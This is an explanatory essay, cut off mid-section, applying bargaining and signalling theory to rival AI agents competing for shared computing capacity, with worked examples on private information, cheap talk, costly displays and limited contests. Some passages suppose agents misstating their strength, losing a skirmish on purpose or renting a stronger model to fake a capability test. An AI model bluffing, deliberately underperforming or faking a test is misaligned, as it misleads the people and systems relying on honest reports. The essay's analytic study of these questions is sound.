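# How rival AI agents reveal, test and hide their strength

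## Why would rational agents fight when a deal costs less?

Suppose two companies rent capacity on the same computing cluster, and each has an AI agent negotiate its share for next month. The agents can agree on a split, or they can fight, for example by flooding the scheduler with requests or blocking each other's jobs. If they fight, one agent ends up with the capacity, but both have wasted some of what they wanted. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think companies might soon deploy agents that use or manage many kinds of common resources, from communication networks and web services to roads.

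Long before AI agents existed, economists and political scientists asked why parties to a dispute go to court or to war when they could settle for something close to the likely result and save the expense. A large part of their answer is that each party often knows its own strength better than its rival does, and can gain by misstating it.

An agent's *strength*, or capability, is whatever determines its chance of winning a fight. On the cluster, that might be the number of requests it can generate or a scheduler flaw that only it has found. *Resolve* is its willingness to bear the costs of a fight, and an agent with plenty of resolve can still be nearly certain to lose. *Private information* is something an agent knows about itself that its rival does not. Because the rival cannot see which sort of opponent it faces, theorists describe the opponent as one of several possible *types*, such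 as weak or strong, and assign each a probability. An *equilibrium* under incomplete information is a set of plans, one for every type of every agent, such that no type could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. The plans must cover even types that do not exist, because the rival reasons about what each possible type would have done.

*Conflict* means any outcome that is worse for every party than some available deal. The term covers lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars, and Hammond and colleagues use it in much the same way. A *rational* agent, which need not be wise or kind, picks the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs.

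### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard statement of this puzzle, as it applies to states. Fearon thought that most explanations of war at the time left it unsolved. Scholars would explain a war by observing that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government existed to stop them. Neither observation explains why the two sides did not find a settlement that gave each of them at least as much as the war would, without the deaths and expense.

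A deal that both sides prefer to fighting nearly always exists. If A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting costs A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, then A expects *p* − *c* from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *d*. A prefers a deal that gives it a share *x*, and B the rest, if *x* is more than *p* − *c*. B prefers that deal if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *d*, which means that *x* is less than *p* + *d*. Both therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d* to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c* + *d*, the combined cost of the fight, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

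In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better under any split that gives each of them at least $31.

Some deals remain better than fighting for both agents even when one is much stronger. If A becomes stronger, *p* rises and the range of these deals shifts in A's favor without changing width. The weaker agent gets a worse deal, but still prefers it to a fight it would probably lose.

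Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, and both sides know that one exists, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If they dislike gambling, the range gets wider. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a deal inside the range. The third assumption looks the most fragile, since a throne or a holy site can't be divided, but Fearon points out that the parties can usually solve this with money, linked issues or lotteries. He notes that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars with one another by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Divisibility is hardly a concern for computing capacity, which can be split into small shares.

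### Two explanations that survive

Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational parties fight even though a better deal is nearly always available. The first is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is that they can't commit to a deal they both prefer, because one of them would have reason to break it later. For example, an agent that expects to be much stronger next month may promise not to reopen the split, but if nothing holds it to that promise, its rival may prefer to fight today. Fearon also allows that an indivisible prize could cause a war between rational states, though he finds this less convincing as an explanation of real wars.

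The first explanation needs both of its halves. Suppose each party to the $100 dispute felt sure of winning. Each would then value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. But two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, a principle that Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. So if their estimates differ, each must have information that the other lacks, and they could resolve the difference by sharing it. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain the fight, and something must also be keeping the parties from sharing what they know.

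### A worked example

A small numerical example shows why rational agents might fight. A and B dispute a prize worth 1. B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only B knows which. B wins a fight with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a fight | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| What B expects from a fight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
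| What A expects from a fight | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shares for B that both prefer to a fight | between 0.2 and 0.4 | between 0.6 and 0.8 |

A bargaining range exists for either type of B, but the two ranges do not overlap, and A does not know which one applies.

Let A make a single offer that B must take or leave, where leaving it means a fight, and let B accept when the offer exactly matches what a fight would bring. Weak B accepts 0.2. Strong B holds out for 0.6. A therefore has two offers worth considering. If it offers 0.6, both types accept and A keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but strong B fights and A expects only 0.2. Write *q* for the probability that B is strong. The low offer is then worth 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 0.8 − 0.6*q*, and this exceeds the safe 0.4 whenever *q* is below 2/3. (An offer in between buys nobody's agreement that 0.2 would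 not have bought, and costs more.)

A faces a risk-return trade-off, because a more aggressive demand gets it more if B gives in but also makes a fight more likely. At *q* = 0.5, A gambles on the aggressive demand, with an expected payoff of 0.5. A fight breaks out half the time and destroys 0.2 in total, so the average loss is 0.1. Neither agent has made a mistake, since A chose the better of its two offers and a strong B was right to refuse it.

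Now suppose A could learn B's type before making the offer. It would offer 0.2 to weak B and keep 0.8, or offer 0.6 to strong B and keep 0.4, so it would keep 0.6 on average. A perfect probe, one that reveals B's type without error, is therefore worth 0.1 to A, which is exactly the waste it prevents. B gains nothing, because with or without the probe, each type gets only what it could have had by fighting: 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong.

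How closely the probe's value to A matches the waste it prevents depends on *q*. Below 2/3, the probe is worth 0.2*q*, all of it saved by avoiding fights. Above 2/3, A would have made the safe offer anyway, so there was no fight to prevent. The probe is then worth 0.4(1 − *q*), all of it taken from weak B, which would otherwise have collected 0.6 by passing for strong. At *q* = 0.9, the probe still earns A 0.04 but prevents no conflict. How much an agent values information about its rival is therefore a poor guide to whether that information prevents a fight.

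Letting A make a second offer would not simply solve the problem. If only strong B refuses the first offer, A knows after a refusal that B is strong and would gladly offer 0.6, since keeping 0.4 beats the 0.2 it can expect from fighting. But if weak B expects a refusal to bring a better offer, it refuses too, and A learns nothing from the refusal.

### Why B cannot simply tell A

The same thing happens if A just asks. A strong B would say that it is strong, and so would a weak B, because A would offer 0.6 instead of 0.2 if it believed the claim. Both types send the same message, which game theorists call *pooling*, so A learns nothing and *q* stays at 0.5.

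Fearon proves a general version of this result for announcements that B can make without giving anything up. In any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Announcements that require a sacrifice can influence A's demand, which is why agents use them to display strength.

One of his two historical examples is July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany, directly and indirectly, that Russia would not stand by while Austria crushed Serbia. The warnings had little effect because German leaders knew Russia would have issued them whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

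The second case is about strength, which makes it closer to the worked example. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. It also knew far more than any European power, with the partial exception of its ally Britain, about how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Russia believed it was overwhelmingly stronger and made no real concessions in the negotiations of 1903. Japan could hardly have changed Russia's mind, since Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops.

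These two cases show that the mechanism can operate among people with a great deal to lose, but not how often it causes wars, because they were picked to illustrate a theory. They also include a motive missing from the worked example. Japan had reason to hide its strength as well as advertise it, because a state that reveals its capabilities and plans may fight worse afterwards. Fearon thought this motive plausible but admitted that nobody had yet worked out its logic.

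### Uncertainty about strength is harder to live with

The prospects of peace depend a good deal on whether A is unsure of B's strength or of B's resolve. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay compared the two kinds of uncertainty without assuming a particular set of bargaining rules. They asked whether any procedure, with any number of offers, messages or mediators, could guarantee peace if each side remained free to reject the settlement and fight.

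The analysis uses the revelation principle to avoid checking every procedure separately. This is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape outcomes. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a simpler procedure in which each side just reports its type, no type has a reason to lie, and the outcomes are the same. If none of these reporting procedures can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

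The first case is uncertainty about costs. In this version of the example, A and B are evenly matched and both know it. A fight costs A 0.1 and costs B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to A and at most 0.4 to B, so both prefer an even split, whatever B's cost. A mediator who doesn't know B's cost could propose this split, and both would accept. Fey and Ramsay show more generally that when the parties agree on the odds and are unsure only of each other's costs, dividing the prize according to the odds always keeps the peace. Conflict can still happen if the rules let A gamble on a single low offer, but a better procedure would prevent it.

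When strength is uncertain, the agents have no agreed odds of winning on which to base a split. A fight is now worth 0.6 to A if B is weak but only 0.2 if B is strong, so when B refuses an offer, A learns something about its own chances as well as B's. In the version with uncertain costs, a refusal would not change A's estimate of its chances.

Fey and Ramsay derive a threshold for the combined costs of fighting in this case. Below it, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. In the worked example, a settlement that always keeps the peace has to give strong B at least 0.6. It has to give weak B just as much on average, or weak B would copy strong B. That leaves A with at most 0.4. But A can expect 0.6 − 0.4*q* from fighting an opponent of unknown type, which is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below one half. A would then rather fight than accept any deal that satisfies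 strong B, and no mediator can guarantee peace unless someone adds money to what A and B are dividing.

The worked example uses *q* = 0.5, the lowest value at which some procedure can keep the peace. A fixed split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would do so, because it gives A what it expects from a fight. Conflict still occurs in the example because A can make one final offer and does better by making a risky one. One can therefore fairly blame the bargaining rules for fighting when *q* is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below 1/2, uncertainty alone is enough to cause it.

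They also show that in any equilibrium that is certain to be peaceful, every type of an agent gets the same expected settlement. Strong B therefore gets nothing extra for its strength unless there is some chance of a fight. An agent that wants to benefit from its strength must either accept that risk or find a way to prove how strong it is.

### Would more intelligent agents avoid this?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level or greater abilities, would be capable enough to reason its way out of this problem. In the part on causes, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's list and argues that capability alone does not remove the causes of conflict.

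Clifton keeps two causes of conflict from Fearon's account, private information and the inability to commit, and adds miscoordination. Two agents may each bind themselves in advance to accept only certain settlements, without knowing what the other has bound itself to, and discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Fearon leaves this out because he assumes that rational parties will settle on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton also sets aside agents that lose nothing by fighting, such as a purely spiteful agent that values its rival's harm. He thinks such extremes are unlikely, although milder spite would shrink the range of acceptable deals and make every other cause worse. He claims that the list is exhaustive apart from a few implausible edge cases, based on an informal argument, not a proof.

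In the worked example, better reasoning would not make a fight less likely. A already computes its best offer perfectly, so a far more intelligent A would make the same offer of 0.2 and face the same even chance of a fight, because it would still lack a fact about B. Greater capability could help if it let B show A that fact, and Clifton takes this possibility seriously. AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of them, or might disclose information only on condition that the other side does not misuse it.

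He gives three reasons why they might fail to do so. Building a more transparent successor takes time and effort, and an agent that stops to build one may fall dangerously behind its rivals. The ability to start a destructive conflict may also arrive well before the ability to inspect another system's inner workings, in which case early AGIs would be little better at this than people are. Finally, some limits may remain however much the technology improves. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations, and even then the rival might be unable to confirm that it had been given the real agent to simulate.

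The first two reasons are predictions about the order in which abilities appear and the pressure of competition at the time, and they could turn out wrong. The third is a conjecture about computation that Clifton argues for without a formal result. His warning about half-measures has even less support. He suggests that modest improvements in agents' ability to commit could make conflict worse, for instance by emboldening them to make threats, but the evidence he cites is unpublished modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind the work. Intelligence does not by itself make one agent's strength visible to another, and this narrower point does seem secure. Hammond and colleagues compare this to adults, who can often stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

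The fact A is missing about B is worth 0.1, and A might learn it in several ways. In a *costly display*, B takes an action that requires giving something up, to change what A believes about B's strength. A *limited contest* is a small fight or trial of strength that both sides see and that does not settle the whole dispute. A *probe* is an action an agent takes to learn about its own or its rival's strength, and it may keep the result to itself. In *verified disclosure*, B reveals its private information in a form it could not have faked.

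## When does a costly display prove strength?

B cannot convince A that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak B would say the same. Game theorists call such a claim *cheap talk*, meaning a message that the sender can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. Cheap talk can still carry information when the sender and the listener want some of the same things.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns more from the message when the two parties' preferences are closer.

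Suppose agent A runs the computing cluster and wants to give agent B exactly the capacity it needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B wants 0.1 more than it needs, and each agent considers a grant that is too large as bad as one that is too small by the same amount. If A trusted an exact figure, B would add 0.1 to it. But A can believe B about whether its need is above or below 0.3. A then grants 0.65 if B says above and 0.15 if B says below, the midpoints of the two intervals. When B needs exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the smaller grant when it needs less than 0.3 and the larger one when it needs more. If B wanted 0.25 more than it needed, A could learn nothing from B's message.

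In the running example, both types of B want as much of the prize as they can get, so even a coarse message fails. Enemies can sometimes communicate more successfully about their intentions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models threatened states that can arm, find new allies or strike first, and finds that cheap talk between adversaries in this setting can change what they believe about each other's aims. A threat may provoke such a response, so it is risky to make. *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2011) lists other mechanisms, including a state's need to keep up its reputation in bargaining. Reputation requires the same party to return under the same name, which an agent on an open platform may not do. These mechanisms don't help much with revealing strength, since a weak B may fully intend to fight.

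### The display must cost the weak more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how actions can be convincing when words are not. In its model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to set wages by what it can see, such as education. Low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs low-productivity workers 1 and high-productivity workers 1/2, and it makes nobody more productive.

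Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A low-productivity worker who bought the education would be left with 0.5, so this worker skips it and takes the wage of 1. A high-productivity worker would be left with 1.25, so this worker buys it. The employer then finds that its educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change its beliefs. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which the types act differently and so reveal themselves. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would sort the workers equally well, so raising it within that range only wastes more on education.

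The same workers can also end up pooling. If half of them belong to each group, the average worker is worth 1.5. An employer that learns nothing from a lack of education pays 1.5 to workers without it, and then nobody gets 1.5 units of education to earn another 0.5. Everyone does better than in the separating equilibrium, where the two groups were left with 1 and 1.25. Spence describes another pooling equilibrium in which everyone gets a little education because the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive, so the requirement persists even though the employer learns nothing from it.

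Spence's central condition is that a signal can distinguish people only if it costs the more capable ones less, but he points out that this is not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, three units would cost the high-productivity group more than they would gain from the higher wage, and one unit would cost so little that the low-productivity group would get it too. He also notes that education might cost less for people with one kind of ability but not another, so it can work as a signal for some jobs and fail for others.

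### Costly, or only costly to fake?

Biologists arrived at a similar idea separately. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed what became known as the handicap principle. He argued that a peacock's tail is a reliable advertisement because only a healthy bird can survive the burden of carrying it. Many theorists doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In Grafen's model, higher-quality animals advertise more and others can trust the advertisement, provided that the same level of advertising harms a poor-quality animal more. This is essentially Spence's condition, with survival and offspring in place of wages.

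An honest signal of strength can cost an animal little or nothing, because the cost of cheating keeps weak animals from faking it. Later theorists, including Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom in 2001, made this point against the popular version of the handicap principle, which holds that honest signals have to be wasteful. Paper wasps, for example, have facial markings that go with fighting ability and seem to cost little to produce. When Tibbetts and Dale altered some wasps' markings in a 2004 study, dominant rivals treated those wasps more aggressively, so the cost of a false marking comes from fights.

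The objection is logically correct, and Spence's own example illustrates it, since raising the education threshold uses more resources without improving the sorting. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models the case directly by adding to ordinary cheap talk a second kind of message that is costly to misreport. In practice, a strong agent should look for displays that it can make with few resources and a weak agent cannot. This matters a great deal in the running example, where the strong agent can spare very little.

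### What each type gains by convincing A

Suppose that once A and B both know B's type, they settle and split equally the 0.2 they save by not fighting. A strong B could get 0.6 from a fight, so it settles for 0.7, while a weak B could get 0.2, so it settles for 0.3. A gets the rest in either case.

If A mistakes strong B for a weak agent and offers 0.3, B can refuse and fight for 0.6. Convincing A of its strength would gain it only 0.1 more, for a total of 0.7. Weak B would gain 0.4 by passing as strong, because it would otherwise get 0.3. A display therefore separates the two types only if it reduces strong B's payoff by at most 0.1 and weak B's by at least 0.4.

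This condition is harder to satisfy than Spence's. In his market, the higher wage is worth an extra 1 to both groups, so a difference in cost is enough to separate them as long as suitable amounts of education are available. Here weak B, the type the display should keep out, has four times as much to gain as strong B. A display that costs strong B 0.1 and weak B 0.2 would not keep weak B out, because weak B's gain would still exceed its cost.

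Simply burning resources cannot prove B's strength, because both types lose the same amount by doing it. Changing the losses from fighting would not help. If strong B would rather fight than take a weak agent's share, as in the example, it gains less than weak B does from convincing A that it is strong. If fighting is so destructive that strong B would take the weak agent's share, both types gain the same amount from moving up to the strong agent's share. In both cases, burning enough to deter weak B would leave strong B with no net gain.

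How much strong B would pay also depends on who has the bargaining power.

| Who gets the 0.2 saved by settling | Known strong B gets | Known weak B gets | Strong B gains by convincing A | Weak B gains by passing as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which makes take-it-or-leave-it offers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both, equally | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B, which makes take-it-or-leave-it offers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

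When A makes the offers, strong B gets 0.6 whether or not A believes it is strong, so it has no reason to give up anything for a display. Weak B can still gain 0.4 by seeming strong. Any incentive for strong B to prove itself therefore has to come from A, which gains 0.1 on average from knowing B's type. Suppose passing a test would lower strong B's payoff by 0.05 and weak B's by at least 0.45. A could promise 0.65 to a B that passes and 0.2 to one that does not. Strong B then breaks even by taking the test, weak B stays away, and A keeps 0.575 on average instead of the 0.5 it expected from gambling on a low offer.

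### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) provides the most widely used classification of costly displays in international relations. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, and the money is gone whatever happens next. Or a leader can *tie hands*, for example by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. A leader who ties hands loses nothing unless the rival challenges the threat and the leader backs down. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war.

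Both signals were meant to show resolve, which sunk costs can do even when every type spends the same amount. The political scientist Slantchev explains that by burning resources, a state shows it values the prize at more than it burned, because otherwise it would have done better to give the prize up. A state that wants the prize more also gains more by winning it. But strong B wants the prize no more than weak B does, and it has a better alternative to a settlement, so burning money can't show that B is strong.

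A sunk cost can reveal strength if its size depends on strength. In an example from the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), victory without a fight is worth 10 more than the status quo, and escalating a crisis lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. The weak challenger would not escalate even if it were sure to win without a fight, so the defender gives way whenever it sees escalation, and there is no war. If escalating lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, the weak challenger sometimes bluffs. The defender then has to resist only 15 percent of the time to limit bluffing, down from 50 percent when escalation was free. Even with some bluffing, the risk of war falls to less than a third of what it was when escalation was free.

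Tying hands can also be evidence of strength, but only if it risks a fight. Suppose B can publicly bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.7, perhaps by handing the negotiation to a program that will accept nothing less. A can concede or refuse. If A always conceded, weak B would bind itself too. If A refuses four times in five, weak B gets 0.7 when A concedes and 0.2 when they fight, which averages 0.3, the same as it gets by admitting that it is weak. Strong B averages 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get by fighting outright. The pledge is informative because a refusal hurts strong B much less than weak B.

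In equilibrium, strong B always binds itself and weak B does so a third of the time. A then believes that a bound B is strong with probability 3/4, and expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it concedes or fights. Compared with the case where A just gambled on a low offer, strong B gains 0.02, but the two sides together lose a little. Fights also become slightly more common, rising from 50 to about 53 percent, so an agent that looks more resolute is not necessarily safer to have on a shared network.

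In both of Fearon's cases, the sender already knows its type when it chooses its signal. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) studies a sender that fixes its policy before it learns its type, and mentions algorithms, AI and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) as ways it might do so. In the running example, if A shares the savings equally but otherwise treats B as weak, B expects 0.45, the average of 0.3 if it turns out weak and 0.6 if it turns out strong and has to fight. If B's owner could bind it in advance to show its true type, and showing it cost nothing, B would expect 0.5, the average of 0.3 and 0.7. The owner would therefore choose to bind B to honesty before learning its type.

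This works only if A can see the policy and knows that B cannot secretly replace it if B turns out to be weak. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr assume this commitment and do not show that AI systems have it. Commitment also does not always lead to full honesty. In one of their examples, an organization handling complaints sometimes commits to a procedure that reveals only part of what it knows.

### What could an AI agent display?

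When an AI agent says "I am strong" in a negotiation, that is cheap talk, however fluently it argues. It could instead try to show its strength by spending computing power, solving a hard problem in public, or putting down a deposit.

An agent can't prove its strength just by spending computing power. An hour on a rented processor costs a weak agent as much as a strong one, so a large bill shows at most that the owner badly wants the prize or has a lot of money. The display is better evidence if the agent has to produce something with the computation. If a strong B can reach a result with computing worth 0.1 and a weak B would need at least 0.4, the result separates them, though only just.

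Buying servers and keeping them is a different kind of display, because the purchase makes the agent stronger. The military equivalent is mobilization. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilizing is a sunk cost that also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning. He finds that this makes bluffing possible. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* adds that such spending can be better than tying hands, since the investment is still useful if deterrence fails. A rival that sees the new servers learns that the agent has become stronger, but may learn little about how strong it was before.

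A hard task solved in public is the most promising of the three, because it can take a capable agent almost no effort and an incapable agent cannot do it at all. In a military example from Slantchev's lecture notes, Israeli aircraft dropped paint bombs on the Aswan Dam during the 1973 war. An air force unable to destroy the dam could not have copied the display. Slantchev adds that such displays are rare, partly because they give the other side time to prepare a defense.

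Few tasks are impossible for a weak agent, and some that look impossible can be solved by luck. Suppose each attempt lowers either type's payoff by 0.05, and failure has no other effect on B's position. Strong B gains 0.1 from success, so it finds an attempt worthwhile if it succeeds at least half the time. Weak B would gain 0.4, so it stays away only if it succeeds at most one time in eight. More generally, when an attempt lowers both types' payoffs equally, weak B's success rate can be no more than a quarter of strong B's for success to prove strength. If attempts don't lower payoffs, any chance of success is enough to tempt weak B. It can also keep trying in private and publish only the success, unless A can see the failures.

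The task must also measure the relevant ability, which on the cluster is winning a fight over the scheduler. An agent can be brilliant at mathematics without having that ability. Developers' published benchmark results have the same problem on a larger scale. Weak B might also have seen the answer before, or rented a stronger model for an hour to find it. With a rented model, the display would cost weak B only the rental price, which in the example would have to be at least 0.4 to deter it from faking strength. A can reduce these risks by choosing a new problem itself and controlling what B can access while working on it, but B is then taking a test set by A rather than just putting on a display.

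A deposit that B gets back whatever happens costs both types almost nothing, so its value as a signal depends on when B loses it. If B forfeits the money by backing down, the deposit is a way of tying hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) analyzes a related mechanism called a reducible cost, which the sender pays up front and can offset later by carrying out its threat. In his experiments, even low reducible costs made threats more credible, whereas sunk costs and tied hands helped only when the costs were high. That is encouraging for deposits, but the experiments measured whether a threat seemed credible, which is a question about resolve rather than strength.

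For the deposit to show strength, B must lose it if B turns out to be weak, much as a carmaker pays out on a warranty when the car breaks down. Slantchev uses warranties as an everyday example of a costly signal, because the maker of a bad car cannot afford to offer a long one. Suppose A settles because B has posted a deposit, and someone then tests B. If the test were as noisy as a fight, weak B would fail 70 percent of the time and strong B 30 percent. A deposit would need to be at least 0.57 to deter weak B, and strong B would then expect to lose 0.17, more than the 0.1 it stands to gain. If weak B fails 90 percent of the time and strong B only 10 percent, a deposit of 0.5 works, because it costs weak B 0.45 on average and strong B 0.05. The money is easier to arrange than the test, and the deposit proves B's strength only if A and B can agree on a test much more accurate than the fight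 they are trying to avoid.

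## What do rivals learn from a limited contest?

A and B can test their strength in a small fight without first agreeing on an examiner. The result is evidence of strength because B, if it is weak, cannot win just by choosing to. For example, two agents that dispute next month's share of a cluster could compete for a single hour of it, and both would see which one got the hour. Armies do much the same when they fight one battle of a longer war.

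### One skirmish

Suppose A and B fight one skirmish before A makes its take-it-or-leave-it offer. B's chance of winning is the same as in a full fight, 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Assume for now that B fights at full strength whether it is strong or weak. A updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If B wins, A's belief that B is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and if B loses, it falls to 0.3.

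If B loses the skirmish, A gambles on the low offer of 0.2 and faces a 0.3 chance of a full fight. If B wins, A's belief is just above 2/3, the threshold beyond which the gamble is no longer worthwhile, so A makes the safe offer of 0.6 and there is no full fight. B is equally likely to win or lose the skirmish, so the overall risk of a full fight falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

The skirmish raises A's average result only from 0.5 to 0.51. If B loses, A makes the same offer it would have made anyway and expects 0.62. If B wins, A switches to the safe offer and gets 0.4, just 0.02 more than the 0.38 it could expect from the gamble.

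The two sides together gain 0.07, because the average waste from full fights drops from 0.1 to 0.03. Of that gain, 0.06 goes to weak B rather than A, because weak B wins the skirmish three times in ten and then gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. Strong B gets 0.6 with or without the skirmish.

These figures leave out what each side uses up in the skirmish itself. If the skirmish reduced each side's payoff by 0.02, A would be 0.01 worse off for ordering it, even though the two together would be 0.03 better off. B is unlikely to offer to compensate A, because only weak B gains from the skirmish, so the offer would reveal that B is weak. The skirmish would prevent most full fights, but it may never happen unless someone else, such as the cluster's operator, arranges it.

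With two skirmishes, the interests of A and of the pair come apart further.

| | No skirmish | One skirmish | Two skirmishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a full fight | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| A's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.531 |
| B's expected payoff | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.418 |
| Both together | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.949 |

A second skirmish is useful to A only if B won the first, as a check on whether B was lucky. If B loses the second, A's belief returns to 0.5 and A goes back to gambling on the low offer. A gains another 0.021 from the extra information, but B loses twice that, and a full fight becomes more likely than after one skirmish. An agent that can order as many tests as it likes could therefore order too many as well as too few.

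The value of a skirmish to A also depends on A's starting belief. If A puts the chance that B is strong below about 0.46, a single skirmish is worth nothing to A, because A would gamble even if B won. If A puts the chance between 2/3 and about 0.82, A would make the safe offer without a skirmish, so the skirmish is worth something only because a loss for B would persuade A to gamble instead.

### What a win is evidence of

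The result here depends heavily on the assumption that B fights at full strength. Strong B has little reason to try hard in the skirmish, since it ends up with 0.6 either way. Weak B gains 0.4 by winning, so it would rent extra capacity for the hour if that improved its odds enough. Strong B may even prefer to lose on purpose. As Slantchev points out in *Feigning Weakness*, a strong party can benefit from surprise if its rival thinks it is weak.

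Even when effort is honest, A can be wrong about why B won. *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd, 2010) surveys models in which contestants choose how much effort to put in. In the simplest of them, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the two sides value the prize at *v*₁ and *v*₂ and use the same resources per unit of effort, the first wins with probability *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂) in equilibrium. A rival that values the prize 7/3 times as much as A does will therefore win 70 percent of the time. So will a rival that values it the same as A but needs only 3/7 of the resources to produce each unit of effort. The first rival has more resolve and the second has more strength, but A can't tell which one it faces from how often it loses.

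### Better offers after each battle

In most disputes, the parties can bargain between battles, so A can learn from B's refusals as well as from the fighting. If B holds out for a better offer, it has to risk another battle first, and the risk is greater if B is weak because it is more likely to lose.

The full fight can be modeled as a series of battles, with A making a new offer before each one. Each battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.02 and has a one-in-five chance of being decisive. B wins a decisive battle at its usual odds. A fight to the finish then takes five battles on average and lowers each side's payoff by an average of 0.1, as before.

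Strong B still holds out for 0.6. Suppose weak B expects A to offer 0.6 after one more battle. Refusing now is worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.52, so weak B would accept 0.52 now. If it instead expects an offer of 0.52 after the next battle, it would accept 0.456 now. A's best plan is to offer 0.456, then 0.52, then 0.6. Weak B accepts the first offer half the time and otherwise takes the second, while strong B waits for the third. If weak B always accepted the first offer, A would treat any refusal as proof of strength and offer 0.6 next, so weak B would do better to refuse.

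At least one battle now occurs three times in four, but most of these wars are short, and the average waste falls from 0.1 to 0.046. A expects 0.426, less than the 0.5 it could get from a single final offer, because weak B knows that a better offer will follow. A would prefer to commit to a single offer if it could.

Economists call this pattern *screening*. The uninformed side sorts its opponents by making increasingly better offers, and the weakest remaining opponents accept each one. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) models war as a costly process in which states risk military collapse while they bargain. The uncertainty can be about either the cost of fighting or the distribution of power. Only the uninformed state makes offers, and they rise as the war goes on.

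Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model has a similar logic but gives each state limited resources. As Slantchev (2002) summarizes it in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, negotiation alternates with fighting, and a state whose resources fall below some threshold loses the war. The attacker does not know how likely the defender is to win a battle. War can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, who then fights to show that it need not concede so much. The version Filson and Werner solved allows for only two types of defender and two battles. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they acknowledge that their earlier work dealt with simple environments and begin to add more structure.

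### Learning from battles and from offers

In the example with rising offers, A learns only from refusals, because an indecisive battle is equally likely against either type. A can therefore only grow more pessimistic as the war continues. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, built a model in which good news from battles can offset bad news from negotiations, and the informed side can also make offers.

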